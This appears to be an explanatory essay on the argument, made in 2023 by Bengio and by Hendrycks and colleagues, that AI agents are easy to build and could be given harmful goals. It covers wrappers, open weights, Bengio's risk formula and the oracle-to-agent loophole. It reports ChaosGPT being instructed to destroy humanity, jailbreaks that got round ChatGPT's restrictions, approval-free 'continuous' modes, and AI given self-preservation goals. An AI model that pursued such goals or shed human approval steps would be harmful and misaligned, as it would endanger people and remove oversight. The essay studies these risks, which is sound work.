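# The argument that goal-directed AI will be easy to build and hard to keep from people who would misuse it

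## Language models, agents and the events of spring 2023

In the spring of 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, began to argue in public that someone might build a dangerous AI on purpose. A few weeks later Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, made a related case with two co-authors. The argument is that once AI systems are capable enough, a person can turn one into an autonomous agent and give it a harmful goal. Some people would do so, and it would be hard to keep the means from them or to stop the result. If this is right, the danger would remain even if developers could reliably get AI to do what its makers intend, because some people giving it instructions would intend harm.

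### What a language model does

A language model is an AI system trained to continue text. Given a passage split into fragments (words or pieces of words), it computes the probability that each fragment in its vocabulary comes next. Ordinary software then picks a fragment, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a paragraph. A good continuation of a question is usually an answer, so a chatbot can be built on a language model.

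The model learns to calculate its probabilities through training, without anyone writing the rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science written with advice from over 100 experts, describes the process. Data pass through layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a numerical strength. When the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts these numbers slightly. The learned numbers are the model's weights.

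In the first and longest stage, pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A second stage, post-training, takes much less computing power. The developer trains the model further on chosen examples, or rewards some outputs and penalises others, until it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. As further safeguards against harmful requests, developers filter inputs and outputs and monitor users.

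Expensive training produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of the file and the computers to run it has the model. Post-training changes the same weights that pre-training produced, so a model's tendency to refuse requests is a property of the weights, and further training can change it.

A language model by itself only produces text. If someone asks one how to book a train, it gives instructions, but the person still has to book the ticket. The model stops computing when its response ends and does not run again until someone sends it more text.

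### What an agent adds

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and taking actions with little human input. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list browsing the web, creating files and delegating work to other agents as typical actions. A programmer turns a language model into an agent by adding software that supplies a goal, memory and tools, and calls the model repeatedly. This software is the wrapper, often called a scaffold in the literature.

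Suppose the goal is a cheap train ticket from Lyon to Milan next Friday. The wrapper sends the model this goal and a list of the tools it may use. The model's output names one of them, such as a timetable search. The wrapper runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again. If the results show that the cheapest train is full, the model's next output may name a later train or a bus. The wrapper stops when the model outputs that the job is done, when the money runs out, or when the user loses patience and ends the run.

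At every step the model is still continuing a text, but software now treats some of that text as commands and feeds the results back to the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes agents from earlier generative AI by their ability to act and directly affect their surroundings.

The amount of human supervision varies. A wrapper can require approval before each purchase or let the agent buy without it. Waiting for approval slows the work down, and people who supervise automated systems tend to trust them too much, so an agent may run with less supervision than it was designed to have.

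Saying that an AI has goals need not imply that it has an inner life, though people who object to the term often hear it that way. A system is goal-directed to the extent that it chooses actions for their effect on some outcome, and chooses different ones when the first do not work. A chess program fits this description, though few people suppose that it cares about winning. Bengio's May 2023 essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that "sets and attempts to achieve its own goals" and can act accordingly. These may be subgoals of a goal that a human supplied, since anything that has to work out how to reach a goal must set intermediate ones, such as finding a timetable in the train example. Bengio reserves "fully autonomous" for an entity whose main goal is to survive and reproduce, and considers that the most dangerous case.

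A month later, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio answered the objection that present AI systems have no intentions. He wrote that AI systems with goals already exist, since most systems trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding some results and not others) have a goal. The programmer specifies it through the reward, and sometimes in plain language.

One can still question whether a language model inside a wrapper pursues a goal or only produces the text that something pursuing the goal would produce. The answer does not change the harm to a person whose bank account the agent has emptied. It could affect how steadily the agent keeps to its goal over thousands of steps, but one can test that by measuring the agent's performance, without settling whether it really has a goal.

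### Who holds the weights

A developer with a finished model can keep the weights and let people use the model from a distance, or it can publish them.

In the first case the model is hosted, meaning that it runs on servers the developer controls. Users reach it through a web page, an app, or an interface for their own programs (an API). The developer can monitor requests, block some of them, close an account, and fix a fault for everyone at once. Customers can sometimes fine-tune a hosted model, or train it further for their own purposes, without holding the weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues list GPT-5, from the American company OpenAI, among the models that could be fine-tuned this way.

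An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. People often call such models open source, but most are not, because the developer withholds the training data and code. Some also have restrictive licences, but people who ignore the licence can still run and modify the model.

Publishing a model's weights has large benefits. A research group without hundreds of millions of dollars can study and adapt a leading model, speakers of a small language can improve it for their own use, and a hospital can run it without sending patients' records to another company. However, the developer can no longer see what people do with the model or withdraw it. A site that distributes the weights can take them down, which will stop many casual users but will not remove existing copies. The developer can publish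 a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it.

An agent can use either sort of model, because the wrapper only needs something that returns text. The choice of model determines whether its developer can cut off the agent operator's access to it.

### Misuse and misalignment

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. Misalignment is a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intended.

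Bengio gives an example of misalignment in which someone asks an AI to fix climate change and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because the instructions did not make clear enough what counts as harm. If a person instead asked for the virus and the AI made it, just as many people would die, but the AI would have done what its user wanted, and better alignment with that user would only have made it more reliable at killing.

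Whether the second case also counts as misalignment depends on whose intentions the system is supposed to match. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that these can be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. A system that obeys a poisoner matches its user's intentions but violates those of nearly everyone else, probably including the company that trained it. Much confusion in this debate comes from switching between these meanings. A developer who promises "aligned" AI may be promising a system that does what the customer says or one that refuses some customers, and only the second would hinder a poisoner.

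"Rogue AI" is similarly ambiguous. In ordinary speech, something goes rogue when it escapes its master. For Bengio in May 2023, a potentially rogue AI was any autonomous AI system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. This definition doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, so it covers an agent built by a murderer as well as one that slipped from its makers' control. Accordingly, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8*, which summarised the essay, listed malicious humans first among the sources of conflict between an AI's goals and humanity's, before badly specified goals and harmful subgoals. However, in the Center's own overview, published the following month, the chapter *Rogue AIs* treats systems that pursue goals against human interests as one hazard and malicious actors who use AI as another, so the murderer's agent would belong,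 at least at first, under malicious actors. Bengio's wider sense is more useful here because the argument is about AI systems that try to carry out harmful goals, whether or not any human meant them to.

### From answers to actions in four months

The rapid spread of ChatGPT helps explain why the argument appeared when it did. OpenAI opened the chatbot, which was built on its language models, to the public at the end of November 2022. It reached 100 million monthly users in two months, according to Mannie (2023), who covered the debate for the Canadian broadcaster Global News. A year earlier, she adds, most people had never heard of a large language model.

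OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. That spring, at least a thousand technology leaders and AI researchers, including Bengio, called for a moratorium on training models more powerful than GPT-4.

The first popular agent programs appeared within weeks of GPT-4's release. Kahn (2023) reports in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Auto-GPT, a free wrapper that let GPT-4 work through tasks by itself, was uploaded on 30 March. By the time his article came out on 15 April, there were many variants, and BabyAGI was the best known. Someone soon told one such program, called ChaosGPT, to destroy humanity, apparently as a joke.

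Bengio's essay followed on 22 or 23 May; sources differ on the date. On 22 June the Center for AI Safety (2023) announced the release of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside. Bengio's FAQ, a long exchange between a sceptic and a worried respondent, came out on 24 June.

The fear of machines with goals of their own is old, but it had lacked an obvious connection to the products people were using. Some AI systems did pursue goals, such as those the Center for AI Safety mentions that won board games or managed the cooling of data centres, but each did only a narrow range of tasks well. Language models could discuss nearly anything but had no goals beyond the passage in front of them. A critic in 2022 could reasonably say that worries about goal-seeking superintelligence concerned a different kind of machine, which nobody knew how to build,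 and that a system that only answers questions was dangerous mainly because of what people did with the answers.

Auto-GPT weakened that reply because it gave a general-purpose model a goal and a way to act, using ordinary software that its author released for free. Bengio wrote in his May essay that language models had little or no agency, but that people could turn them into goal-driven systems, "as shown with Auto-GPT".

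The argument also posed a problem for a safety proposal that Bengio himself favoured. He held that the safest AI would have no agency and would offer only a scientific understanding of the world. A developer can choose to build such a system, but if agency is easy to add afterwards, the system's safety depends on the restraint of everyone with access to the model, not only on the developer's choice. Bengio proposed starting with a ban on giving autonomy and agency to AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

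The early agents posed little danger. Kahn quotes Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thought agents could be much more powerful than language models alone and could easily imagine them slipping out of control. The most immediate risk he named was that an agent would accidentally run up a large bill with OpenAI, since each call to GPT-4 cost money. The first version of BabyAGI, written by the venture investor Nakajima, listed steps but did not carry them out; other developers added that ability. In June, Bengio granted that AI was not yet competent enough to wreak havoc on anyone's instructions, but asked about AI five or ten years from then.

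Three years later, agents are ordinary commercial products. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues report that the use of agents and the autonomy developers allowed them both rose sharply during 2025. They also report that in early 2026 an agent program called OpenClaw and its derivatives became the fastest-growing open-source projects in history.

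## The argument as stated in 2023

Bengio laid out his May essay rather like a proof, with two hypotheses, two definitions and three claims, some of which have objections and replies attached. He does not mention people who want to do harm until after the third claim.

### From two hypotheses to three claims

The first hypothesis is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine because brains are biological machines. Bengio believes that scientists generally accept this. He writes that anyone who disagrees must either suppose that intelligence has a supernatural ingredient or reject computational functionalism, the view that intelligence consists of causal relationships and computations that do not depend on the material carrying them out.

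The second hypothesis is that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally surpass human intelligence, because computers have other advantages. A program can copy itself onto every machine it has access to, and the copies can pool what they learn. It can also read the whole internet fairly quickly, while a person takes in information slowly despite the brain's large capacity. Bengio grants that brains evolved some built-in aids to learning that AI still lacks. But evolution was limited to about 12 watts per brain, while a cluster of 10,000 chips of the kind used to train language models draws about a million watts.

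The argument uses the definitions already given of a potentially rogue AI and an autonomous goal-directed entity. Claim 1 is that, if both hypotheses hold, people could build a superintelligent AI (one smarter than humans across the board) that is autonomous and goal-directed. Developers already train goal-directed systems by reinforcement learning, so the only missing part is superintelligence, which the hypotheses imply is possible. Bengio adds that people would probably state the goals in ordinary language, which would let almost anyone give the AI a malicious goal, even if the AI understood it imperfectly.

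The first hypothesis is that a machine with human-level intelligence is possible. When Bengio explains the second, he restates the first as a much stronger claim, that "we understand principles" that can produce such intelligence. People knew from birds that heavy things could fly long before they could build an aeroplane. The hypotheses therefore support a claim about what is possible, but not about when it will happen. In the June FAQ, Bengio gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence. Before ChatGPT and GPT-4, he would have said 20 to 100. This estimate is a judgement about the pace of research, and one can accept both hypotheses while disagreeing with it.

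Claim 2 is that a superintelligent, autonomous and goal-directed AI would be potentially rogue if its goals did not strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. This is close to true by definition, since "potentially rogue" only means that the system could behave catastrophically. Bengio accepts that such an AI need not cause harm and that future designers may align their systems well enough. But he argues that nobody has yet worked out how to do this, and that the difference in power between the AI and humans may amplify even a slight misalignment.

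Claim 3 combines these and says that, under the two hypotheses, people could build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they know the principles for building superintelligence. It adds to Claim 1 only that the system is not well aligned, which two decades of work on AI safety suggest is easy to bring about. The claim is that someone *could* build a system that *could* behave catastrophically, and Bengio is explicit that he is not saying anyone necessarily will build one. He raises and concedes the objection that "could" does not mean "will", and says that the scenarios in the rest of the essay have to supply the reasons for expecting that somebody will.

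The Center for AI Safety's newsletter condensed all this into three steps: machines could surpass human abilities, people can turn them into agents, and such an agent could pursue goals that conflict with human values. This version also concludes only that such a conflict is possible.

### "Genocidal Humans"

The first scenario, headed "Genocidal Humans", supposes that people know the recipe for a rogue AI. Bengio argues that the fastest way to get an actual one is for a person with the skills and the means to build it on purpose and give it the explicit goal of destroying humanity or part of it. He lists motives familiar from existing violence: anger, often over injustice; hatred arising from racism, conspiracy theories or cults; sociopathy; and psychotic episodes. The damage is currently limited because people in these conditions are somewhat rare and a single person generally lacks the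 means to cause a catastrophe. A public recipe for a rogue AI would provide those means, especially if many people could get the code and the hardware.

He contrasts this with nuclear weapons, which take huge capital and expertise to build and destroy a city or a region. A rogue AI might take far less to build, and its effects would not be local.

Bengio also addressed two hopes. The first is that developers will find a failsafe way to align powerful AI with human values. He pointed out that OpenAI had designed ChatGPT to avoid bad behaviour, but within months people had found ways to "jailbreak" it, or get round its restrictions with cleverly written requests. The second hope is that few people will have access to powerful AI. He expected that if hardware kept getting cheaper and open-source developers stayed prominent, any hacker would probably be able to add their own general instructions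 to a freely available model. They might use it for minor money-making schemes, disinformation or genocide, though he thought no AI of 2023 was powerful enough for genocide.

Bengio writes that knowing the recipe is "only a matter of time, according to Claim 3", but Claim 3 doesn't support this. It covers only what people could do once they know the principles of superintelligence, and gives no reason to think they will learn them. He is more careful in his summary at the top of the essay, where he says that one or a few genocidal people are enough *if* someone discovers a recipe and it is generally accessible.

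Bengio thought that this scenario alone justified massive investment in policy and research. The essay then describes unintended routes, such as harmful subgoals and competition between developers, which he considers broader but less well understood. He calls deliberate creation the fastest route and the simplest to understand, but does not call it the most likely.

### Deliberate release as malicious use

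*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by four kinds of cause: intentional (malicious use), structural (an "AI race" in which competition pushes companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems), accidental (accidents inside organisations) and internal ("rogue AIs", the difficulty of controlling agents more intelligent than people). An agent that someone unleashes on purpose therefore falls under malicious use, in section 2.2, "Unleashing AI Agents", rather than under rogue AIs.

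Hendrycks and colleagues are not entirely consistent in how they use the term "rogue AIs". In Section 2.2 they write that malicious actors could intentionally create them, but the chapter titled "Rogue AIs" keeps malicious use separate from loss of control. The distinction matters mostly for the remedies. Against malicious use, they want AI companies to offer dangerous capabilities only through cloud services and to check who their customers are. Developers would have to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before publishing it, and would be legally liable for harm. Against loss of control, they put more weight on technical research, for example into detecting hidden functions in a model. No amount of this research would stop a person who wanted the agent to do harm, which someone who read only the "Rogue AIs" chapter might miss.

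Section 2.2 begins by contrasting agents with tools such as hammers and toasters. Since people can choose an agent's goals, they could choose dangerous ones. The main example is ChaosGPT, whose instructions included destroying humanity, establishing global dominance, and attaining immortality. It compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent tweets meant to influence people. Hendrycks and colleagues say it failed because it could not make long-term plans, hack computers, or survive and spread.

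ChaosGPT is good evidence that it takes little effort to make an agent and give it a monstrous goal. It is weaker evidence that people would do so in earnest, since whoever gave the instruction was apparently joking, and it is no evidence of how a capable agent would fare.

Hendrycks and colleagues then list groups who might unleash an AI. Some would want to cause harm: they mention psychopaths and sociopaths, whom they put at around 3 percent of the population, people whose livelihoods automation has destroyed, and apparently stable individuals who one day start shooting. Others would mean well, or at least would not think of themselves as attackers. People attached to a chatbot companion may demand autonomy for it. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly regards AIs as humanity's rightful heirs, and the AI scientist Richard Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession" to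 AI. (Welcoming a successor in principle is some way from planning to release one.)

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a wider scenario than Bengio's, in which an unleashed AI could cause mass destruction even if nobody told it to harm anyone. In that case the harmful goal must come from the AI, so the danger depends on misalignment. If AI reliably does what its users intend, the danger remains only when the person who releases the agent also supplies the harmful goal.

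In the introduction to their chapter on malicious use, they also argue that when many people have access to a dangerous technology, one of them is enough to cause devastation, even without malicious intent. If ten research groups could publish a risky model and nine think it unwise, the tenth can still publish it.

### The common argument in six premises

Neither Bengio nor Hendrycks and colleagues list everything their argument needs. Put together, it comes to this:

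1. AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe will exist.
2. People can easily make such an AI into an agent.
3. They can give the agent a harmful goal, and it will pursue that goal.
4. Someone will want to do so.
5. Nobody can close off access to all the people who want to.
6. Defences may fail to stop the agent.

It follows that someone may deliberately cause a catastrophe with an AI agent, whether or not developers have solved misalignment.

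Bengio's claims in May concerned superintelligence, but the premise about capability does not require it. In June he wrote that an AI need not be supremely intelligent or completely general to be a major threat if it has the right skills, such as hacking, manipulation or developing new technologies. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to create bioweapons would be dangerous even if it could not iron a shirt. Requiring only a few dangerous skills makes the first premise easier to satisfy but the last one harder to defend. It is fairly clear why defences might fail against an AI that is smarter than everyone, but some further reason is needed to think they would fail against a less capable one.

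Both texts treat it as more or less established that a model can be turned into an agent, since wrappers such as Auto-GPT had just appeared. Bengio notes in the FAQ that one could write a wrapper even around a system designed only to answer questions.

Bengio argues more fully that people can choose an AI's goal. One objection in the FAQ is that intelligence and goals may be inseparable, so that nobody could swap a murderous goal into a system whose basic instructions forbid harm. Bengio answers that although humans cannot easily drop a goal such as compassion, some people ignore it, and nearly everyone takes on new goals at work. Researchers also routinely change the goals of learning machines, and can make one concentrate entirely on winning at Go. This is convincing about people who train a system themselves, but less so about people who use a system that someone else trained to refuse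 them. For that second group, Bengio relies mainly on the jailbreaks.

Bengio supports the premise that someone will want to do it by suggesting motives and pointing to the history of genocide and war. Hendrycks and colleagues support it with their list of groups. Neither text estimates how many of these people would also have the necessary skill and persistence.

The premise about access, as worded above, is stronger than what any of the argument's proponents believed. They thought access could be restricted, but would stay open unless governments and developers acted. Bengio contrasts nuclear material, which is hard to obtain, with software that anyone can download, but he also recommends that neutral international organisations keep control of the most powerful systems. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments could track the specialised chips needed for frontier AI much as they track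 uranium.

The May essay has very little about defence. In June, Bengio addressed the objection that a rogue AI would have to defeat a humanity that also has powerful AI. He agreed that safe AI could help but declined to rely on it alone. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have an advantage in one field, engineered disease, because an infection can spread around the world before anyone has a defence ready. 100 days after scientists sequenced COVID-19's omicron variant, a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans had caught it. This is a serious argument about pandemics, but it does not automatically apply to an agent that attacks banks or power grids.

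### The poll and its formula

The FAQ opens with a poll for experts in AI and policy, who are asked to assign probabilities to most of these premises. Its four statements all assume no relevant structural or regulatory change in society.

- **A:** within 10 years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **B:** if A is true, someone on Earth will intentionally instruct such an AI to achieve something that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
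- **C:** if A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong self-preservation goal or with subgoals of its own.
- **D:** if A is true and B or C happens, existing defensive measures will protect humanity from catastrophe.

With PA, PB, PC and PD as the probabilities of the four statements, Bengio approximates the risk of catastrophe as

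PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle part is the probability that at least one of B and C happens. The chance that nobody gives a malicious instruction is 1 − PB, and the chance that nobody creates a dangerously misaligned system is 1 − PC. Multiplying them gives the chance that neither B nor C happens, which is then subtracted from 1. The outer terms are the probability that the AI exists and the probability that defences fail.

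The argument has no separate term for access. Access is covered partly by the cost in statement A and partly by B and C, because a person must be able to reach the AI to instruct it. This is why Bengio can say that restricting access a thousandfold would lower the total by almost as much. There is no term for refusals either. Read literally, B becomes true as soon as somebody gives the instruction, so a model that refuses has to count as one of the defences in D.

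Suppose PA is 0.5 and the other three probabilities are each 0.9. The chance that neither B nor C happens is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so the middle term is 0.99. The result is 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.1, or 4.95%. If researchers solve misalignment completely, so that PC is zero, the middle term falls only to 0.9 and the result is still 4.5%. These values are illustrative, and the table varies them.

| Case | PA | PB | PC | PD | Risk |
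|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.95% |
| Misalignment solved | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| No malicious instructions | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| Malicious instructions unlikely | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.55% |
| Malicious instructions unlikely, misalignment solved | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5% |
| Better defences | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.495% |
| Worse defences | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 24.75% |

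Solving misalignment lowers the middle term by PC × (1 − PB), which is small if someone is nearly certain to give a malicious instruction. Getting rid of all malicious people would also leave a risk of 4.5%, because misalignment would remain. When PB is only 0.1, however, solving misalignment cuts the risk about ninefold, from 4.55% to 0.5%. The claim that solving misalignment would leave most of the danger in place therefore depends heavily on a high PB.

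Defence has a more direct effect, because its term multiplies everything else. Someone who puts PD at 0.999 gets a risk of about 0.05% without disputing any other premise.

Bengio's own estimate of the chance of successful defence was much lower than the one in the example. In July 2023, according to ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023), he gave a 50% probability that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and more than 50% that AI or humans would turn it against humanity at scale. He put the chance of holding off such attacks at "maybe 50 per cent", and his overall figure was about 20%. For the formula to produce 20% from these estimates, the middle term has to be about 0.8. Most of the difference from 4.95% comes from setting PD at 0.5 instead of 0.9.

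### What the formula assumes

Multiplying 1 − PB by 1 − PC is correct only if B and C are independent given A, meaning that one happening would not change the probability of the other. They probably are not, since cheap and easy access would make both more likely, but the error cannot be large. However B and C are related, the probability that at least one happens is between the larger of PB and PC and their sum. With both at 0.9 and the other values as before, the risk must be between 4.5% and 5%. With both at 0.1, it must be between 0.5% and 1%, and the formula gives 0.95%.

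Using one number for all defence is a bigger simplification. The same PD has to cover both an accident and an attack by someone who chose the target and removed the safeguards, and it has to cover all attempts together. If there were 100 attempts and each were an independent test of the defences, a PD of 0.9 would require a success rate of about 99.9% against each one. If instead the same defence works against all of them or none, the number of attempts hardly matters.

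The worked example also held PD fixed while PC fell to zero. But Bengio says that using AI for defence probably requires safe and aligned AI, so solving misalignment could improve the defences too. If PD rose from 0.9 to 0.95, the risk would fall to 2.25%, less than half the original figure. As worded, D concerns only existing defensive measures, so the poll leaves this benefit out. However, statement C covers people who deliberately give an AI a survival goal, perhaps without meaning any harm, and a technical solution to misalignment would not by itself stop them.

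Since nobody knows the four probabilities, Bengio recommends averaging the product over a distribution of values, for example from a poll of experts. This can give a different answer from averaging each probability first. For example, suppose two experts are both certain that B or C will happen. One puts PA at 0.9 and PD at 0.5, which gives a risk of 45%. The other puts PA at 0.1 and PD at 0.9, which gives 1%. The average of their results is 23%, but putting their average PA and PD into the formula gives only 15%, because it ignores that the expert who thinks the AI is more likely to come soon also has less confidence in the defences.

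The averaged estimates are still opinions, not measurements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing off humanity, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that inside an AI company, a stated 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. But the comparison between 4.95% and 4.5% is more reliable than either figure. Both are multiplied by PA and PD, which cancel out of the ratio, so solving misalignment removes about a tenth of the risk whatever the values of PA and PD, provided they are the same in both cases. Two people who disagree a hundredfold about the total risk can still agree on that fraction if they agree about PB and PC.

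## Turning a model that answers into an agent that acts

The premise that people can easily turn a capable AI into an agent is partly a claim about software, and the simplest way to check that part is to write the software out. A basic wrapper runs these steps:

1. Assemble one text from the goal, a list of the available tools and a record of everything done so far.
2. Send this text to the model and ask for the next action.
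3. If the model's output is that the job is finished, stop.
4. Otherwise, run the tool that the output names.
5. Add the action and its result to the record, and go back to step 1.

Programmers require the model to give its choice in a fixed format so that the program can find the name of the tool. They also cap spending or the number of passes to stop a confused model from looping forever. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long job the wrapper has to shorten the record, or store parts of it elsewhere and fetch them later. According to Kahn, early programs like Auto-GPT used Pinecone, an existing database service, for this kind of memory, and LangChain, a free tool, to link the calls together.

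Suppose the secretary of a rowing club wants to remind every member who has not paid this year's subscription. She gives the wrapper that goal and tools for reading her files, comparing lists and sending email.

| Pass | Action the model chooses | Result the wrapper records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files in the club's folder | 14 files, including "members" and "payments" |
| 2 | Open those two files | 62 members, 53 of them with a payment |
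| 3 | Compare the lists | Nine members have not paid |
| 4 | Email the nine | Eight messages delivered, one address rejected |
| 5 | Look for that member in last year's list | A different address |
| 6 | Email the new address | Message delivered |
| 7 | Report that the job is finished | None; the wrapper stops |

Neither the secretary nor the programmer foresaw the rejected address, and no line of the wrapper deals with it. The rejection became part of the text, and a sensible continuation was to look for another address. All the knowledge of clubs, payments and email comes from the model, so the same wrapper would do a different job if somebody changed the goal and perhaps the tools. The wrapper doesn't check whether the goal is decent, so any objection has to come from the model or from somebody watching.

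*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, separates three properties of agents that are easy to confuse. An agent's action space is the set of things it can do, which depends on its tools. The complexity of the goals it can handle depends on the model and its memory. Its autonomy depends on how someone has configured it.

Autonomy is the easiest of the three to change. According to Auto-GPT's instructions on PyPI, a site that distributes Python software, after each action the user can type "y" to approve one command, "y" with a number to approve several in a row, or "n" to quit. The user can also start the program in "continuous" mode, which removes the approvals. Stein mentions that Claude Code, a current coding agent from Anthropic, has a similar setting, which the company named "dangerously-skip-permissions".

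### A safe oracle inside the loop

In his June 2023 FAQ, Bengio thought the safest kind of AI was an "oracle", which only answers questions. He was quite confident that people could build superhuman oracles and that these would be safe because they would have no goals, autonomy or drive to preserve themselves. But he added that it would not be conceptually difficult to write a wrapper that used an oracle to work out how to achieve goals. He wrote that Auto-GPT had done this with ChatGPT, and that the result was not yet dangerous because ChatGPT was not smarter than people.

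A useful oracle, meaning a model that only answers questions, can say what someone in a given position should do next to achieve some aim. A program that sends the oracle this question, carries out the answer and includes the result in the next question is an agent, even though the oracle itself has no aims. An oracle that couldn't answer such questions would be much less useful, because a doctor choosing a treatment or an engineer planning a bridge needs answers to questions of the same kind.

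In 2011, before there were language models that could be turned into agents, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, introduced the term "tool AI" for software that works out a good action and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one. Karnofsky described a tool as first calculating which action would maximise some quantity, then summarising the calculation for the user. An agent does the same calculation but then executes the action. He argued that programmers could keep the two steps apart, as they do in most software, and that a very intelligent tool would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

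Karnofsky presented the separation between finding an answer and acting on it as good news, which it is for a developer who wants a tool. Bengio's wrapper uses the same separation to make an agent. If the difference between a tool and an agent is whether the program displays the answer or carries it out, then a user can turn a tool into an agent without understanding anything about how the model found the answer.

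Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why people would want to turn a model that answers into an agent that acts. The first is economic. If a person checking a trading program's decisions accounts for half the delay, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the whole process, and a rival firm that removes the person will win. The second is that people generally want the result more than the advice, as a driver using Google Maps would rather be at the destination than have directions to it.

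Branwen's other reason is that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and when to look something up will tend to outperform one that can't. An agent can also match any tool by only answering questions, so in principle it never has to do worse. Branwen acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful.

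These claims are about what people will choose to build, while Bengio's is about what they could build from a system that someone else had deliberately kept passive. Branwen was also thinking mainly of systems trained by reinforcement learning. A wrapper instead gets its intelligence from a model that learned mostly by predicting text, and uses a thin layer of ordinary software to act. Branwen later added to the essay that the danger of planning inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a 2020 language model, proved so good at imitating agents.

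Still, the economic reason makes Bengio's premise easier to satisfy. Someone who wants a destructive agent probably won't have to invent a wrapper, because businesses will already have written many for tasks like selling insurance and fixing software. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems more agentic because it makes business sense and users want it. *Tools want to become agents*, a short post from the earlier debate, describes a stranger route to agency. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available, the best plan may be to let the AI act, since it is itself one of those resources and probably the most capable.

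### Bengio's Scientist AI and its loophole

Bengio kept working on the passive alternative, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, designed to explain the world without acting in it. Its world model generates theories that could explain a set of observations. An inference machine then uses those theories to estimate the probability that a proposed answer to a question is correct. The system keeps no memory from one question to the next and has no lasting goal.

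They argue that a dangerous agent needs three things, each a matter of degree: intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goal-directedness. Removing any one should prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Scientist AI is meant to be very intelligent but have no goals, and its only "actions" are the probabilities it outputs. They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when nothing in the evidence favours either. A program that plays chess prefers winning, while one trained only to estimate accurately how likely each side is to win has no such preference.

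However, Bengio and colleagues concede that the wrapper defeats this design. A user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers with external software, and feed the observations back in. They add that someone might do this by accident.

One extra line of code can turn a machine that only gives probabilities into an agent. At each pass, a wrapper program lists some possible actions and gets from the machine the probability that the goal will be achieved if someone takes each one. If the probabilities for three actions are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, the wrapper picks the third because it has the highest, carries it out, adds the result to the question and repeats the process. If the programmer changes "highest" to "lowest", the system works against the goal, even though the machine's answers are exactly the same. Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness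 as a preference between the goal and its opposite, and here one word in the wrapper sets that preference.

One practical difficulty is that something has to propose the actions. With ten options at each of 20 steps, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible plans, too many for any program to ask about. A machine that only judged plans would therefore make a clumsier agent than a language model, which proposes an action directly. But Scientist AI is also meant to generate hypotheses, and a program can request a proposal by asking it what a competent agent would do next.

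Bengio and colleagues propose using Scientist AI as its own guard. A second copy would estimate the probability that a question or its answer leads to harm, and the system would withhold the answer if that probability exceeded a set threshold. The guard must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. This is a reasonable plan for an organisation that runs the system on its own computers and wants the guard there, but it does not stop someone else from running a separate copy without the guard. Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures cannot solve the problem alone and that laws and treaties are also needed, which the FAQ also concluded.

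So the oracle argument applies even to Bengio's own best attempt at a safe design. That design could still be very valuable, because it addresses the danger that an AI acquires harmful goals nobody gave it. A wrapper around a trustworthy oracle would at least pursue the goal its user chose, but that reliability would also help a user who chose a harmful goal.

### ChaosGPT

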